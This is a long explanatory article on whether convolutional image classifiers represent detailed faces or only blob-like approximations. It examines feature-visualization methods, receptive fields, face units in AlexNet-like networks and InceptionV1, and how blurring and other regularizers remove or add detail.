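# Do convolutional image classifiers learn detailed faces or only blob-like approximations?

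## What counts as a detailed face, and three explanations for its absence

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an image-recognition program that applies the same small filters at every position of a picture, layer after layer, and ends with a score for each possible label. According to *Image Classification with CNNs* (2025), a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues, CNNs dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers, a different architecture, have taken over since 2021. Much of the research on what individual parts of an image network detect dates from the CNN years.

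One of its tools is feature visualization, which starts from a blank or random image and changes the pixels in small steps to make a chosen part of the network respond more and more strongly. The final image shows what that part responds to most strongly.

In June 2016, the blogger auduno published *Peeking inside Convnets*, a post with a set of such pictures made from a CNN called VGG-S. One showed a collar with what auduno called a "spooky flesh-colored blob" where the wearer's face should have been. In the post, auduno suggests three possible reasons: the visualization process lost the face, the network didn't need to learn its details, or it lacked the capacity to learn them. Choosing between them requires some knowledge of how these networks work and a more exact definition of "details".

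### From pixels to class scores

In a small example from Li and colleagues, the input is a picture of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. A filter is a block of 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights. At each position, the network multiplies the 75 weights by the 75 values underneath, sums the products and adds a constant, which gives one number. Sliding the filter over all positions gives a 28 by 28 grid of numbers, called a channel. Six filters give six channels. The next layer takes these as input, and each of its filters spans all six. Between layers the network sets negative numbers to zero. After the last of these layers, further layers without any spatial layout turn the grids into one score per category. Training on many labelled photographs sets the filters by nudging all the network's weights in whatever direction improves the score of the correct label.

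The word "unit" can mean a whole channel or a channel at a single position. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, studied a near copy of the 2012 network AlexNet. The copy's fifth layer has 256 channels, each with 13 by 13 positions, so it has 256 units in the first sense and 43,264 in the second.

Each of those numbers depends on a limited patch of the original picture, its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width of the patch for a network with a single path from input to output:

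r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁)

The sum runs over the layers, kₗ is the filter width in layer l, and s is the stride, the number of places a filter moves at each step. Two layers of five-pixel filters with a stride of one have a receptive field of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 pixels. With a stride of two in the lower layer, the receptive field grows to 1 + 4 + 8 = 13 pixels. At the end of the convolutional layers, it reaches 195 pixels in AlexNet and, in two later networks, 212 in VGG-16 and 483 in ResNet-50. A typical training image is 224 pixels wide.

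Even in an old CNN, a unit near the end can cover a whole face, while a unit near the beginning covers at most a corner of an eye. The effective patch is smaller than the nominal one because pixels near the centre carry more weight. Consistent with this, the learned filters respond to edges and colour contrasts in the lowest layer and to larger structures, such as eyes, further up.

### Faces without a face label

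Object-classification networks are usually trained on the ImageNet challenge set, in which every photograph carries one of 1,000 labels. None of the labels is "face", and Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, count only three that name people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. But people also appear in photographs with other labels, sitting in barber chairs, walking huskies or playing volleyball, and about 17% of all the images contain at least one face.

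A network can therefore benefit from detecting faces even if it never has to label one. Yosinski and colleagues found that channel 151 in the fifth layer responds to human, cat and lion faces. They think faces provide partial information that helps the network choose other labels. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) gives examples of such labels. In InceptionV1, a CNN from 2014, activity patterns whose visualizations look like people raise the scores for things people use, wear or do, such as "flute", "bow tie" and "basketball". The network doesn't need to tell one flautist from another to do this, and it may not need to represent facial features such as noses accurately.

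### Four levels of face structure

"Detailed" and "blob-like" are too vague to test. Psychology has terms for what lies between them, though these are contested. *A Review and Clarification of the Terms "holistic," "configural," and "relational"* (Piepers and Robbins, 2012) distinguishes isolated features, such as an eye or a mouth, from two kinds of relation between them. First-order relations are the basic layout, with the eyes above the nose and the nose above the mouth, and people are thought to use them to detect that a face is present. Second-order relations are the exact spacings, which help to tell one person from another. *Impaired configural processing for other-race faces revealed by the Thatcher illusion* (Utz and Carbon, 2026) likewise distinguishes the base arrangement that all faces share from the subtler differences needed to identify someone. Four levels are useful for judging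 what a network represents.

Isolated parts means that recognizable eyes, noses or mouths are present, in any position. A portrait cut into pieces and shuffled, with the mouth at the top and an eye in each bottom corner, meets this level but not the next.

Coarse arrangement means dark and light patches roughly where the eyes, nose and mouth would be. A pale oval with three dark blobs, two above and one below, meets this criterion but not the one for configuration, because no blob is shaped like an eye or a mouth.

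Configuration means correctly shaped parts in their correct relative positions. The average of several hundred portraits, aligned at the eyes, has configuration but lacks identity detail, because it doesn't depict any particular person.

Identity detail means the differences in shape and texture that separate one person's face from another's. A sharp passport photograph has them.

The levels are not strictly cumulative, since the three blobs have the arrangement but no recognizable parts. A plain flesh-coloured oval meets none of the four levels. The term "configural" can be misleading here because psychologists normally use it for the second-order spacings, which this scheme counts as identity detail.

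The coarse arrangement of light and dark regions is enough to detect a face. A well-known computer model by Sinha, described in *The importance of contrast features in rat vision*, detects faces with twelve comparisons of brightness between pairs of facial regions; an eye region, for example, should be darker than the forehead. In *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences*, Stein, Peelen and Sterzer (2011) presented pictures to one eye of each of 13 adults while flashing strong patterns into the other, and measured how long each picture took to reach awareness. Three-blob patterns reached awareness sooner upright than upside down, and the advantage was larger for dark blobs on a light head than for light blobs on a dark head. This effect did not require fine texture, so a unit whose preferred image is blob-like could still detect faces well.

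### Three explanations and what they predict

On the artefact explanation, the network represents face detail but the preferred image fails to show it. The method used to make the image could remove the detail. Unconstrained visualizations fill with fine-grained noise, so researchers suppress fine grain, and *Feature Visualization* (2017) notes that the common ways of doing so also discourage genuine edges. auduno's procedure blurred the image between steps.

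A variant of this explanation does not depend on blur. Suppose that one unit responds to wide-set eyes, another to long noses and a third to heavy brows, and that each responds only weakly and also responds to other things. Together they could specify a face quite precisely, yet the preferred image of each would look like a smudge. *Feature Visualization* describes units that respond to odd mixtures, such as one that fires for cats, foxes and cars, and concludes that single units may be the wrong thing to study. The activation-atlas article adds that networks rarely use units in isolation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a precedent from the brain, in which researchers recording from the prefrontal cortex could still decode the details of a task after leaving out every neuron that was individually selective for them. If face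 detail is spread out in this way, even a perfect picture of what one unit prefers would miss it, and only pictures made for combinations of units could show it.

According to the need explanation, the network itself lacks face detail because training never rewarded it. The best controlled evidence on how this might work comes from *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), in which Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on synthetic pictures that varied in shape, texture and colour. When the labels depended on only one of these features, the other two became harder to decode from the network's activations than before training, but could still be decoded above chance. When shape and colour predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured colour. In some layers of AlexNet, shape ended up less decodable than in the untrained network, even though it perfectly predicted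 the label.

Coloured shapes are very different from photographs of people, but the result suggests that a classifier will not learn a feature just because it is useful if an easier feature does the same job. A pale oval above a collar may help it recognise "bow tie" as well as a detailed face would. The result is also a reason to avoid too strong a version of the need explanation, which should predict weak face detail rather than none.

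The capacity explanation is that the network lacks face detail because its architecture or size cannot hold it alongside everything else. Small receptive fields are an unlikely cause in late layers, where a unit can cover a whole face. A shortage of units is more plausible. auduno counted about 50 dog-related units among the 512 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-S, and just one that clearly detected cat features. But the need explanation fits that count equally well, because ImageNet labels dogs by breed (Irish setter, basset, Rottweiler), so training on it rewards detail in dogs. Separating need from capacity requires changing the training task or the network.

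| Test | If artefact | If need | If capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visualize the same units by a better method | Detail appears | Images stay coarse, unless the method itself adds detail | Images stay coarse, unless the method itself adds detail |
| Decode identity from a whole layer | Works well | Works poorly, though above chance | Works poorly |
| Train the same architecture on faces as well as objects | Little changes | Detail appears and object accuracy holds | Detail stays absent, or object accuracy falls |
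| Train a larger network on objects alone | Little changes | Little changes | Detail appears |

The detail-spread-over-many-units variant differs from the rest of the artefact column in the top row, where better pictures of single units would stay coarse.

More than one explanation can apply to the same network. A network with too few units will presumably first lose whatever its labels reward least, so need and capacity both contribute, and a blurring visualization can hide part of what remains. Different explanations may also apply at different levels of detail. The method may well hide configuration that the network represents, while identity detail is missing because no label required it.

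### Responding, carrying and using

People discussing face units often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a unit responds to faces, that the network represents facial detail somewhere, and that the network uses this detail to classify images.

Responding is the easiest to establish, by showing the network many pictures and recording the unit's activity, but the result depends on which pictures are used. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel whose nine strongest training images were all of dog faces, but which also fired for the flowers on a blanket. Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from such recordings. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) lists some who report units devoted to a single thing, some who prefer to speak of object detectors and some who stress distributed codes, and suggests that part of the disagreement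 may come from measures of selectivity that are not comparable. A strong response to faces also doesn't show how much detail the unit detects, because a unit driven by three dark patches and a unit driven by a detailed face could both respond strongly.

To find out what information a network contains, researchers freeze it and train a simple classifier, called a linear read-out, on its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes the prediction as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations in a layer, W and b are the weights and constants that the read-out learns, and g turns the result into a guess, for example about whose face it is. If the read-out succeeds, the information is in the layer. If it fails, the information may still be there in a form that no linear classifier can extract, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. A more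 powerful classifier might extract it, but may also learn the task by itself instead of revealing what the network had already computed.

Testing what a network has learned also requires comparing its read-out with one from an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen decoded shape, texture and colour well above chance from networks with random weights. Some face information could presumably be decoded from such networks too, so a read-out that beats chance is not enough to show that a network learned anything about faces during training.

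The strongest claim is that a network uses facial detail, because a layer can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, though only some of those signals predicted how people categorized it. They also report that a CNN unit's selectivity has been a poor guide to its importance for the task, although other experiments found interpretable units whose manipulation changed the network's behaviour. *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks* (2018) found that one network's next-to-last layer represented many shape and texture features of faces, but its final decision used only a subset of them.

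The direct way to test whether a network uses some information is to remove or alter it and see whether the output changes. If a read-out can easily find the shape of the eyes in a layer's activations, but erasing it leaves the score for "bow tie" unchanged, then the network was not relying on eye shape for that label. The artefact and need explanations would each be partly right, because the layer would contain detail that the preferred image misses and the task does not need.

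## What feature visualizations of face units show

Training changes a network's weights while the photographs stay fixed. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

### From noise to a preferred image

The procedure starts with an image x of random noise. Running it through the network gives the activation aᵢ(x) of the chosen unit i. The gradient, ∂aᵢ/∂x, then gives the rate at which the activation would rise if each colour value of each pixel rose. Each value rises slightly if this rate is positive and falls slightly if it is negative, and the cycle repeats with the new image. In the network that Yosinski and colleagues studied, an image has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 values, and any of them can change at each step. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps.

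The arithmetic is easier to follow with a made-up unit that has only two input values, p and q, and the activation a = 3p − 2q. Its gradient is (3, −2), so raising p increases the activation and raising q lowers it. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, the first step gives p = 0.3 and q = −0.2, and so a = 1.3. Each further step adds another 1.3, and the values grow without end. Unrestricted searches on real units also run to extreme pixel values, along with fine-grained noise. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty R, which is large for unnatural images, and look for

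x* = argmax (aᵢ(x) − R(x))

where "argmax" means the image that makes the expression as large as possible. With R = p² + q², the search for the two-value unit stops at p = 1.5 and q = −1.

In practice, Yosinski and colleagues replace the penalty with an operation r that follows the gradient step:

x ← r(x + η ∂aᵢ/∂x)

Here η is the step size, and r might shrink all the values slightly or blur the image, which loses some detail. They tried 300 random combinations of four such operations and chose four combinations that complemented each other.

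The picture also depends on what the search maximizes. If it maximizes a single unit at one position, pixels outside the unit's receptive field have zero gradient, so the picture is a patch no larger than that field. If it maximizes a whole channel's activation, summed over all positions, each copy of the pattern raises the total, so copies tile the canvas. A channel that detects eyes therefore produces a canvas full of eyes with no face around them, even though in photographs those eyes would be in faces.

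The third option is to maximize a class score, which tends to produce whole objects in their usual surroundings. *Feature Visualization* favors the raw score over the probability calculated from it, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely. Class pictures also suffer from repetition. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, describe earlier ones that contained several ostrich heads without bodies, or eyes without faces. They explain that each gradient step both strengthens the ostriches already in the image and starts new ones. A network without a face label has no class score to maximize for faces, so any picture of what it responds to in faces generally has to come from its hidden units.

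### The face channel in an AlexNet-like network

Channel 151 in the fifth layer of Yosinski's network is a hidden unit that responds to faces. Its nine strongest training patches all show human faces, and the researchers discovered its response to cat and lion faces only when they tried other images. Using a live webcam, they saw that it kept responding when the scale, pose, lighting and surroundings changed.

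Their software displays nine synthesized images for the channel next to the nine photographs. The paper does not describe the synthesized images, though it lists eyes and faces among the things a viewer can recognize in a hand-picked gallery of the network's pictures. For channel 111, which fires for cats, it mentions catlike fur and ears. The paper also prints one picture for every channel in the five convolutional layers, including 151, all made with a setting that blurs the image every fourth step. That setting tended to give coarser patterns in the researchers' comparison on the "gorilla" class, so any lack of fine features in the printed picture of channel 151 is weak evidence about the channel.

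The channel's tolerance for variation is another reason to expect a vague picture. If a unit responds about equally to many different noses, changing the nose's shape hardly changes the activation, so the gradient hardly moves the image toward any particular nose. The vague picture would be accurate for that unit, but other units could still represent the nose.

### Faces in successive layers of InceptionV1

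A group at OpenAI spent thousands of hours studying individual units, many of them in InceptionV1. The network's main blocks run from 3a, fairly near the input, to 5b, just before the class scores. In 3a, some units combine the outputs of curve and circle detectors to detect small circles and eyes. Crude detectors of very small heads appear by 3b.

A visualization of a unit as early as layer 3a cannot show a detailed face, whatever later layers represent, because the unit's receptive field covers only part of a large face or the whole of a tiny one, which has few pixels for detail. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes the channel visualizations from 3a as tilings of small patterns.

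The pictures become more complex in later layers. According to the appendix, 4a has a channel for dog eyes, 4d has channels for dog snouts and for primates, and many units in 4e distinguish between animal species. But a larger receptive field allows more detail without guaranteeing it. In 5b, where the fields are largest, most pictures are what the appendix calls "nonsensical collages".

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* applied feature visualization to patterns of activity across many units, averaged over similar image patches. In 4a, its map of these patterns has one vague area for mammals. People and animals have separate areas by 4b, and in 4c the area for people includes many variations, from a single person to a crowd. The animal heads in 4c are still fairly generic collections of eyes, fur and noses. This may be partly due to the averaging, which would tend to blur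 differences between heads.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the weights between the network's units to learn how it detects dog heads. They found two parallel sets of units, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other. Units in later layers take input from both sets and respond to a dog's head facing either way.

The weights in these connections specify where the parts go. Head detectors excite a unit for a head with a neck only on the side where the head belongs. Units that combine left-facing and right-facing heads respond to each in a different place, so that the snouts meet at the same point. Olah and colleagues remark that the network could instead have detected a jumble of isolated eyes, fur and snout.

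Yet they also say that the preferred image of the direction-independent unit has impossible geometry. This makes sense if each facing direction adds to the activation, because the search can then increase the activation by drawing parts of both directions at once. The image lacks the layout of a head even though the connections leading to the unit contain information about that layout, and blurring is not the cause. This supports the artefact explanation, at least for dogs.

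The analysis depends on an interpretation of the weights that Olah and colleagues still planned to test by editing them. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* offers some independent support. It tested networks on computer-generated objects seen from many angles. Networks that learned to distinguish categories of left-right symmetric objects developed units that respond alike to mirrored views, even when the training images included no faces. A human-face detector could therefore have two mirrored halves even if no training image was labeled as a face. It is less certain how far the findings extend beyond InceptionV1. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, describes other architectures as largely unexplored in this respect.

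### Dog heads and human faces compared

InceptionV1 is trained to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog, but not to distinguish human faces. The architecture, training run and visualization method are the same for its dog-face and human-face units, so a consistent difference in visible detail between them would help narrow down the explanations.

If the visualizations showed sharp dog heads but vague human faces, the best explanation would be that the network learns only the detail its classification task needs. A general fault in the method could not explain the difference, because the same method produced the dog heads. Those heads would also show that the network can represent a head in detail. Limited capacity might still contribute if the network had too few units for both and training gave most of them to dogs. The same pattern would also appear if the network spread human detail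 thinly over many units.

If both kinds of picture were vague, the method or the architecture would be the more likely cause. If both were sharp, that would be evidence against the explanation that the network learns only the detail it needs for classification, at least at that level of detail, because detail in human faces didn't help it predict any of the labels.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because fur has a distinctive texture that a search can produce anywhere in the image, while skin is smooth. Even an accurate picture of a human face may therefore have less visible detail.

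The researchers list the parts that dog units respond to, but give human units labels such as "human". For dogs, Olah and colleagues mention eyes, snout, fur and tongue. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) add that some dog-head units come in versions for short and long snouts, the kind of detail that helps to separate breeds. Human units appear in that paper as counterparts, in "human vs dog" versions of the same feature and in mirrored pairs of units for a person beside an animal. Human detectors excite each unit in these pairs on the side where the person should be, and other units, mainly dog detectors, inhibit it on that side.

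*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) calls unit 483 of InceptionV1 a generic person detector and reports that it responds to people's faces but not significantly to drawings of faces. A drawing can have all the parts of a face in the right places, so the unit must also depend on something else, perhaps the colour or texture of skin. If other networks also detect people partly by their skin, that would help explain the flesh-coloured blob in auduno's picture, but one unit in a different network is weak evidence that they do.

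None of these articles gives a count of human-face units. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 units, according to Distill, the online journal that published this research, and Olah and colleagues say only that a large number of them are for dog-related features. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* labels 24 example units, and three of the labels are about dogs (eyes, snouts and dogs on leashes) and one is about primates, but none mentions a human face. OpenAI's public website Microscope has pictures of every unit in several vision networks, so someone could count the face units, but they would need a rule for what qualifies as one.

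Human-face units also appear in networks other than InceptionV1. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) summarized the images that most activate each unit of VGG-M, another ImageNet network, and found detectors for both dog and human faces, at different sizes in different layers.

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) restricted the search to images that a second network, trained to reconstruct photographs, could produce. This method gave the pictures of hidden units more realistic colour and texture overall, but it drew the faces of humans and other animals badly, with examples in three different layers. This result counts against a simple contrast between sharp dog faces and vague human ones. If training that rewards detail in dogs were enough to guarantee good pictures, the animal faces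 should have come out better than the human ones. A weakness in the image-producing network seems a likelier cause of the bad faces.

Newer work suggests that older methods also lost detail in dogs. *VITAL* (2025) compared synthesized pictures and real photographs of five dog classes on a two-dimensional map of activations in the next-to-last layer. The photographs formed five separate clusters. Pictures from Fourier-based methods, which build an image out of wave patterns as *Feature Visualization* does, all fell on a single point far from any of the photographs. Pictures from *VITAL*'s own method fell near the centres of the correct clusters, and *VITAL* reports that known breeds were recognizable in them.

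The network evidently distinguishes the breeds, since it separates photographs of them. The older visualizations failed to show this because of an artefact of the method. However, the new method pushes its images towards the statistics of real photographs, so it could be adding some of the detail itself. ImageNet has no comparable set of human face classes on which to repeat the test.

The published descriptions fit the need explanation, but they do not establish that dog visualizations are more detailed than human ones, because the researchers chose which units to describe and did not score the images for detail. The *VITAL* result also shows that the detail in a dog visualization depends heavily on the method used to produce it.

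### Units with several preferred images

A single picture can also mislead because many units respond to more than one kind of image. Unit 143 in block 4a of InceptionV1 is a warning against reading too much into a pair of eyes. Its ordinary picture looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. To check this, *Feature Visualization* made several pictures at once and rewarded them for differing from each other. For each picture, it calculated how strongly every pair of channels i and j in a layer fires together:

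Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(x, y) × aⱼ(x, y)

The sum runs over all positions (x, y). The search then maximized the unit's activation minus the similarity between the pictures' G values. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves. One of the photographs that activated the unit showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

The unit mostly detects fur, and the face-like arrangement in the first picture was incidental. However, rewarding differences between the pictures can make unrelated things, including eyes, appear in them.

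Other units respond to unrelated things. Unit 55 in 4e, which fires for cats, foxes and cars, also fires for cat legs, and Olah and colleagues report that its visualizations contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They suggest that such mixtures let the network use fewer units. For example, a unit in 4c detects cars and little else, but the next block spreads this information over several units that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together.

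Facial detail could be spread out in the same way, though dog detectors would be poorly suited to storing it because people and dogs often appear in the same photograph.

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* deals with mixed units by changing the starting image. For a hidden unit, Nguyen and colleagues took the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated it most and recorded each image's activations in a layer of the network. They reduced these activations to 50 numbers per image and then to two, used those two numbers to place the images on a map, and grouped them into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 images nearest the centre and started a separate search from that average instead of from noise. For the bell pepper class score, the method produced a single red pepper from one starting point and green peppers on the plant from another.

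Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on an AlexNet-like network. In the first two layers, changing the starting image made no noticeable difference to the pictures. From the third layer on, pictures for the same unit varied in rotation, pose and colour, and in higher layers they showed different numbers and kinds of object. The pictures also had more natural colours and a more coherent layout than earlier visualizations. They conclude that networks trained on labels learn the overall structure of objects as well as telltale colours and textures.

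Some of that structure could come from the starting image, since an average of 15 similar photographs contains a rough layout. But the search often produced an object that didn't follow the outlines in the average and was a different size, so it did more than sharpen the starting image.

A preferred image can completely fail to show that a unit responds to faces, as happened with one of their units. The unit is in the sixth layer, the first after the convolutional ones, and the images that excite it include turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, trucks and human faces. Searches for its preferred image ended in something like a turtle with goggles, even when they began from an average of human faces or of automobiles. Another technique, which traced the activation back to regions of the photographs, highlighted human heads among other things.

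Circular shapes resembling goggles dominated the pictures, so the unit may detect a round shape common to heads, wheels and diving masks. Nguyen and colleagues could not determine whether such units combine separate concepts or belong to a code spread over many units. Either way, counting only the units whose pictures look like faces would miss some units that respond to faces.

### The level of face structure in the pictures

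Isolated facial parts are the easiest features to find. The descriptions of animal pictures mention eyes, snouts, ears and whiskers, which people can evidently recognize without a photograph. Some pictures also show a coarse arrangement of parts. In the picture for unit 143, two eyes are in roughly the right place on a dog's head, although the unit mainly detects fur.

It is harder to establish that face units detect how facial parts are arranged. The visualization of the direction-independent dog unit fails to show this, because it combines parts in a way that no real head could. Visualizations of the left-facing and right-facing units would be a fairer test, since adding the opposite view would not increase either unit's activation.

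For human faces, the published descriptions support at most the claim that the units learn a coarse arrangement of facial parts. Yosinski and colleagues could recognize faces in some of their pictures, but a face can be recognizable without correctly shaped parts, as long as it is more than a flesh-coloured oval.

These accounts give no evidence that pictures from object-trained networks contain details specific to one person's face. Producing such a picture would normally require a unit, or a combination of units, that responds to one person more than to others. Goh and colleagues found units for individuals, including Donald Trump, in CLIP, a family of networks trained to match images with captions. The model they studied most closely uses a CNN to process images. Its Trump unit also responds to his slogans and, more weakly, to his associates, so it does not detect facial detail alone.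 It does show that a CNN can learn a unit largely specific to one person when recognizing who is in the picture helps with the training task.

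## How the visualization method removes or adds detail

A picture of a face unit depends on both what excites the unit and which images the visualization method can produce. Blurring can remove features that the unit responds to, while a model of natural images can add features that the unit ignores. A blob from 2015 and a complete face from 2026 could therefore be pictures of very similar units.

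### Why an unrestricted search produces noise

Yosinski and colleagues suggest an explanation for the fine-grained noise based on the first layer's filters, which detect edges at various scales. Photographs have much more contrast at coarse scales than at fine ones. Across ImageNet's validation images and four separately trained networks, the five filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, while the five for the finest edges averaged 5.4.

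Fine edges produce weaker signals than coarse ones in photographs, so for both to influence a second-layer unit equally, the fine edges' connection weights have to be about 17 times larger. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so a small increase in a fine-edge filter's activation raises the unit's activation about 17 times as much as an equal increase in a coarse-edge filter's. The search therefore adds mostly fine edges, and it can make their signals much stronger than they are in photographs.

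Yosinski and colleagues call this a tentative hypothesis. They assume that a filter's average activation is representative of its whole range, which was true of most units they looked at. They add that rare features in later layers might be overrepresented for a similar reason.

Another likely cause, according to *Feature Visualization*, is that networks skip filter positions to shrink their grids. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two filter positions and the pixels in between fall under only one. This makes the gradient stronger at some pixels than at their neighbours, which produces a checkerboard in the image.

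These causes are unrelated to faces, so fine grain in a picture is not evidence that a unit detects fine facial features. But the edge of an eyelid is about as fine as the noise, so methods that reduce the noise can also affect the edge.

### Decay and clipping

Decay multiplies every pixel value by a number slightly below one after each step. Yosinski and colleagues' network takes images with the average ImageNet image subtracted, so decay pulls the picture towards that average. This stops a few extreme pixels from dominating, but it also fades cheeks and eyelashes in the same proportion, so it can lower the contrast of a face without favouring its coarse features. When Yosinski and colleagues made the decay too strong, the search failed.

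Clipping sets some pixels to zero. One version clears the pixels whose values are closest to zero, and one of the researchers' four chosen settings clears half the image this way. The other version clears the pixels that contribute least to the activation. It estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying its three colour values by their gradients, adding up the products and ignoring the sign. Another of the four settings clears 90% of the pixels this way.

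Clipping can leave only sparse outlines of the important regions. In a face, it would probably remove smooth areas such as the cheeks and forehead before it removed the eyes and mouth. A unit that responds to a whole face could then look like one that responds to separate parts. This can't have happened in the printed picture of the face channel in the fifth layer, because that picture was made with no clipping and almost no decay, which left blurring as the only strong restriction.

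### A worked example of blurring

Blurring weakens fine patterns much more than coarse ones. Suppose that a unit is linear and gives the same weight w to two patterns. The coarse one is the contrast between dark eye regions and the paler skin around them, and the fine one is the edges of the eyelids. Let x be the strength of one of these patterns in the image. Each step adds ηw, where η is the step size, and the blur then leaves a share s of the total:

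x ← s(x + ηw)

The pattern stops growing when x = s(x + ηw), which gives

x* = ηw × s / (1 − s)

If 99% of the coarse pattern survives each blur, its strength settles at 99ηw. If only half of the fine pattern survives each blur, its strength settles at ηw. The unit weights both patterns equally, but the coarse one ends up 99 times stronger, so the picture shows a blob.

These shares are realistic. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels keeps a share exp(−2π²σ²/P²) of the contrast in a striped pattern that repeats every P pixels. With σ = 1, the share is 99% for a period of 44 pixels and 50% for a period of 5.3 pixels. In a face 100 pixels wide, the eyes are about 45 pixels apart and the edge of an eyelid is a few pixels thick.

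The imbalance grows as the search runs longer. After ten steps, the coarse pattern is about 9.5 times as strong as the fine one. By then the fine pattern has almost reached its limit, but the coarse pattern takes about 460 steps to come within 1% of its limit. Blurring only every fourth step, as Yosinski and colleagues did, would not change the final ratio, because both patterns would gain 4ηw between blurs and end up four times as strong as they would with a blur at every step.

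Real units are not linear, and their gradients may favour fine patterns to begin with. If they favoured them by a factor of 17, as the ratio of 90 to 5.4 suggests, the coarse pattern would still end up almost six times as strong as the fine one.

Blurred pictures are therefore poor evidence about whether a unit responds to eyelids, lips or the shape of a nostril. They are better evidence about the coarse arrangement of a face, because a blur of this strength would leave dark patches for the eyes in a face 100 pixels wide. If a picture shows a plain flesh-coloured oval without those patches, the blur was stronger, the face was much smaller, or something other than blurring explains their absence.

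Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a more general way to think about such restrictions. Maximizing a(x) − λR(x), where a is the activation, R a penalty and λ its strength, is the same as finding the most probable image under

π(x) ∝ exp(a(x)) × exp(−λR(x))

The second factor acts as a prior, an assumption about which images are likely before the unit has any influence. In the example, blurring has the same effect as a penalty of x²(1 − s)/(2ηs) on each pattern. This penalty is 99 times as high for the fine pattern as for an equally strong coarse one, so blurring in effect builds in the assumption that faces are smooth.

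### Gentler ways to suppress noise

Instead of blurring the image, researchers can penalize its total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. In the supplement to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues explain that this preserves sharp edges better than blurring. They also found that blurring worked just as well if they combined it with random shifts and gradually reduced the blur during the search. The linear example shows why reducing the blur helps. If the blur stops once both patterns have settled and the search continues for 100 steps, the coarse pattern grows from 99ηw to 199ηw and the fine one from ηw to 101ηw, so the ratio between them falls from 99 to about 2.

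Nguyen and colleagues use a similar sequence to reduce repetition. They start with heavy smoothing, which tends to produce a single blurry object in the middle of the image, and then sharpen it by updating the central pixels more often than those near the edges. For a face unit, this should make one centred head more likely than an image full of eyes, but it also builds in the assumption that there is one central object.

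Jitter randomly shifts the image by a few pixels before each step, so a pattern that excites the unit only at one exact position gains little. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to five degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. Nguyen and colleagues report that jitter often gives crisp, high-resolution pictures, but that the colours remain unnatural and the fragments don't form a coherent whole. A face unit might therefore yield sharp eyes in the wrong places.

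These transformations also limit how precise a picture can be. Rescaling a face by 5% changes a 45-pixel distance between the eyes by about two pixels, and rotating it by five degrees moves a point 50 pixels from the centre by more than four. If a unit responded only to one exact spacing, it would be hard to find a picture that excited it after every transformation. This matters little for the configuration of a face but could hide some of the detail that distinguishes one person from another.

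The search in *Feature Visualization* also adjusts the strengths of the broad and fine waves that make up the image, instead of the pixel values. The waves are scaled to match photographs, in which broad waves are stronger, so broad patterns develop faster. Fine patterns can still grow for as long as the gradient keeps adding to them, whereas repeated blurring limits their strength. A vague face made this way is so better evidence of a vague preference than one made with blur, provided that the search ran long enough. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the change only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different images. Its images were still improving as the number of steps increased exponentially, which suggests that the searches had not finished.

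### Fixing the amount of fine detail

The wave method works less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to make class pictures for a vision transformer and found that the pictures had much more energy in the fine waves than photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

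Their own method, MACO, separates each wave's magnitude, or strength, from its phase, which determines where its crests fall. It fixes the magnitudes at their average in natural images and searches only for the phases:

φ* = argmax E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))]

Here r is the fixed magnitudes, φ is the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves into an image. The operation τ takes a random crop of the image and adds noise, and E averages over these random changes. Fel and colleagues chose to optimize phase because psychophysical experiments have found that people are more sensitive to differences in phase than in magnitude in images.

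MACO can arrange fine waves into an eyelid or leave them scattered as texture, but it can't remove them. Every full picture it makes has the same total amount of fine structure, so it can't produce a smooth oval on an empty background, even if that is what the unit responds to. The presence of fine structure in a MACO picture is therefore no evidence of what a face unit detects, though the way it is arranged could be.

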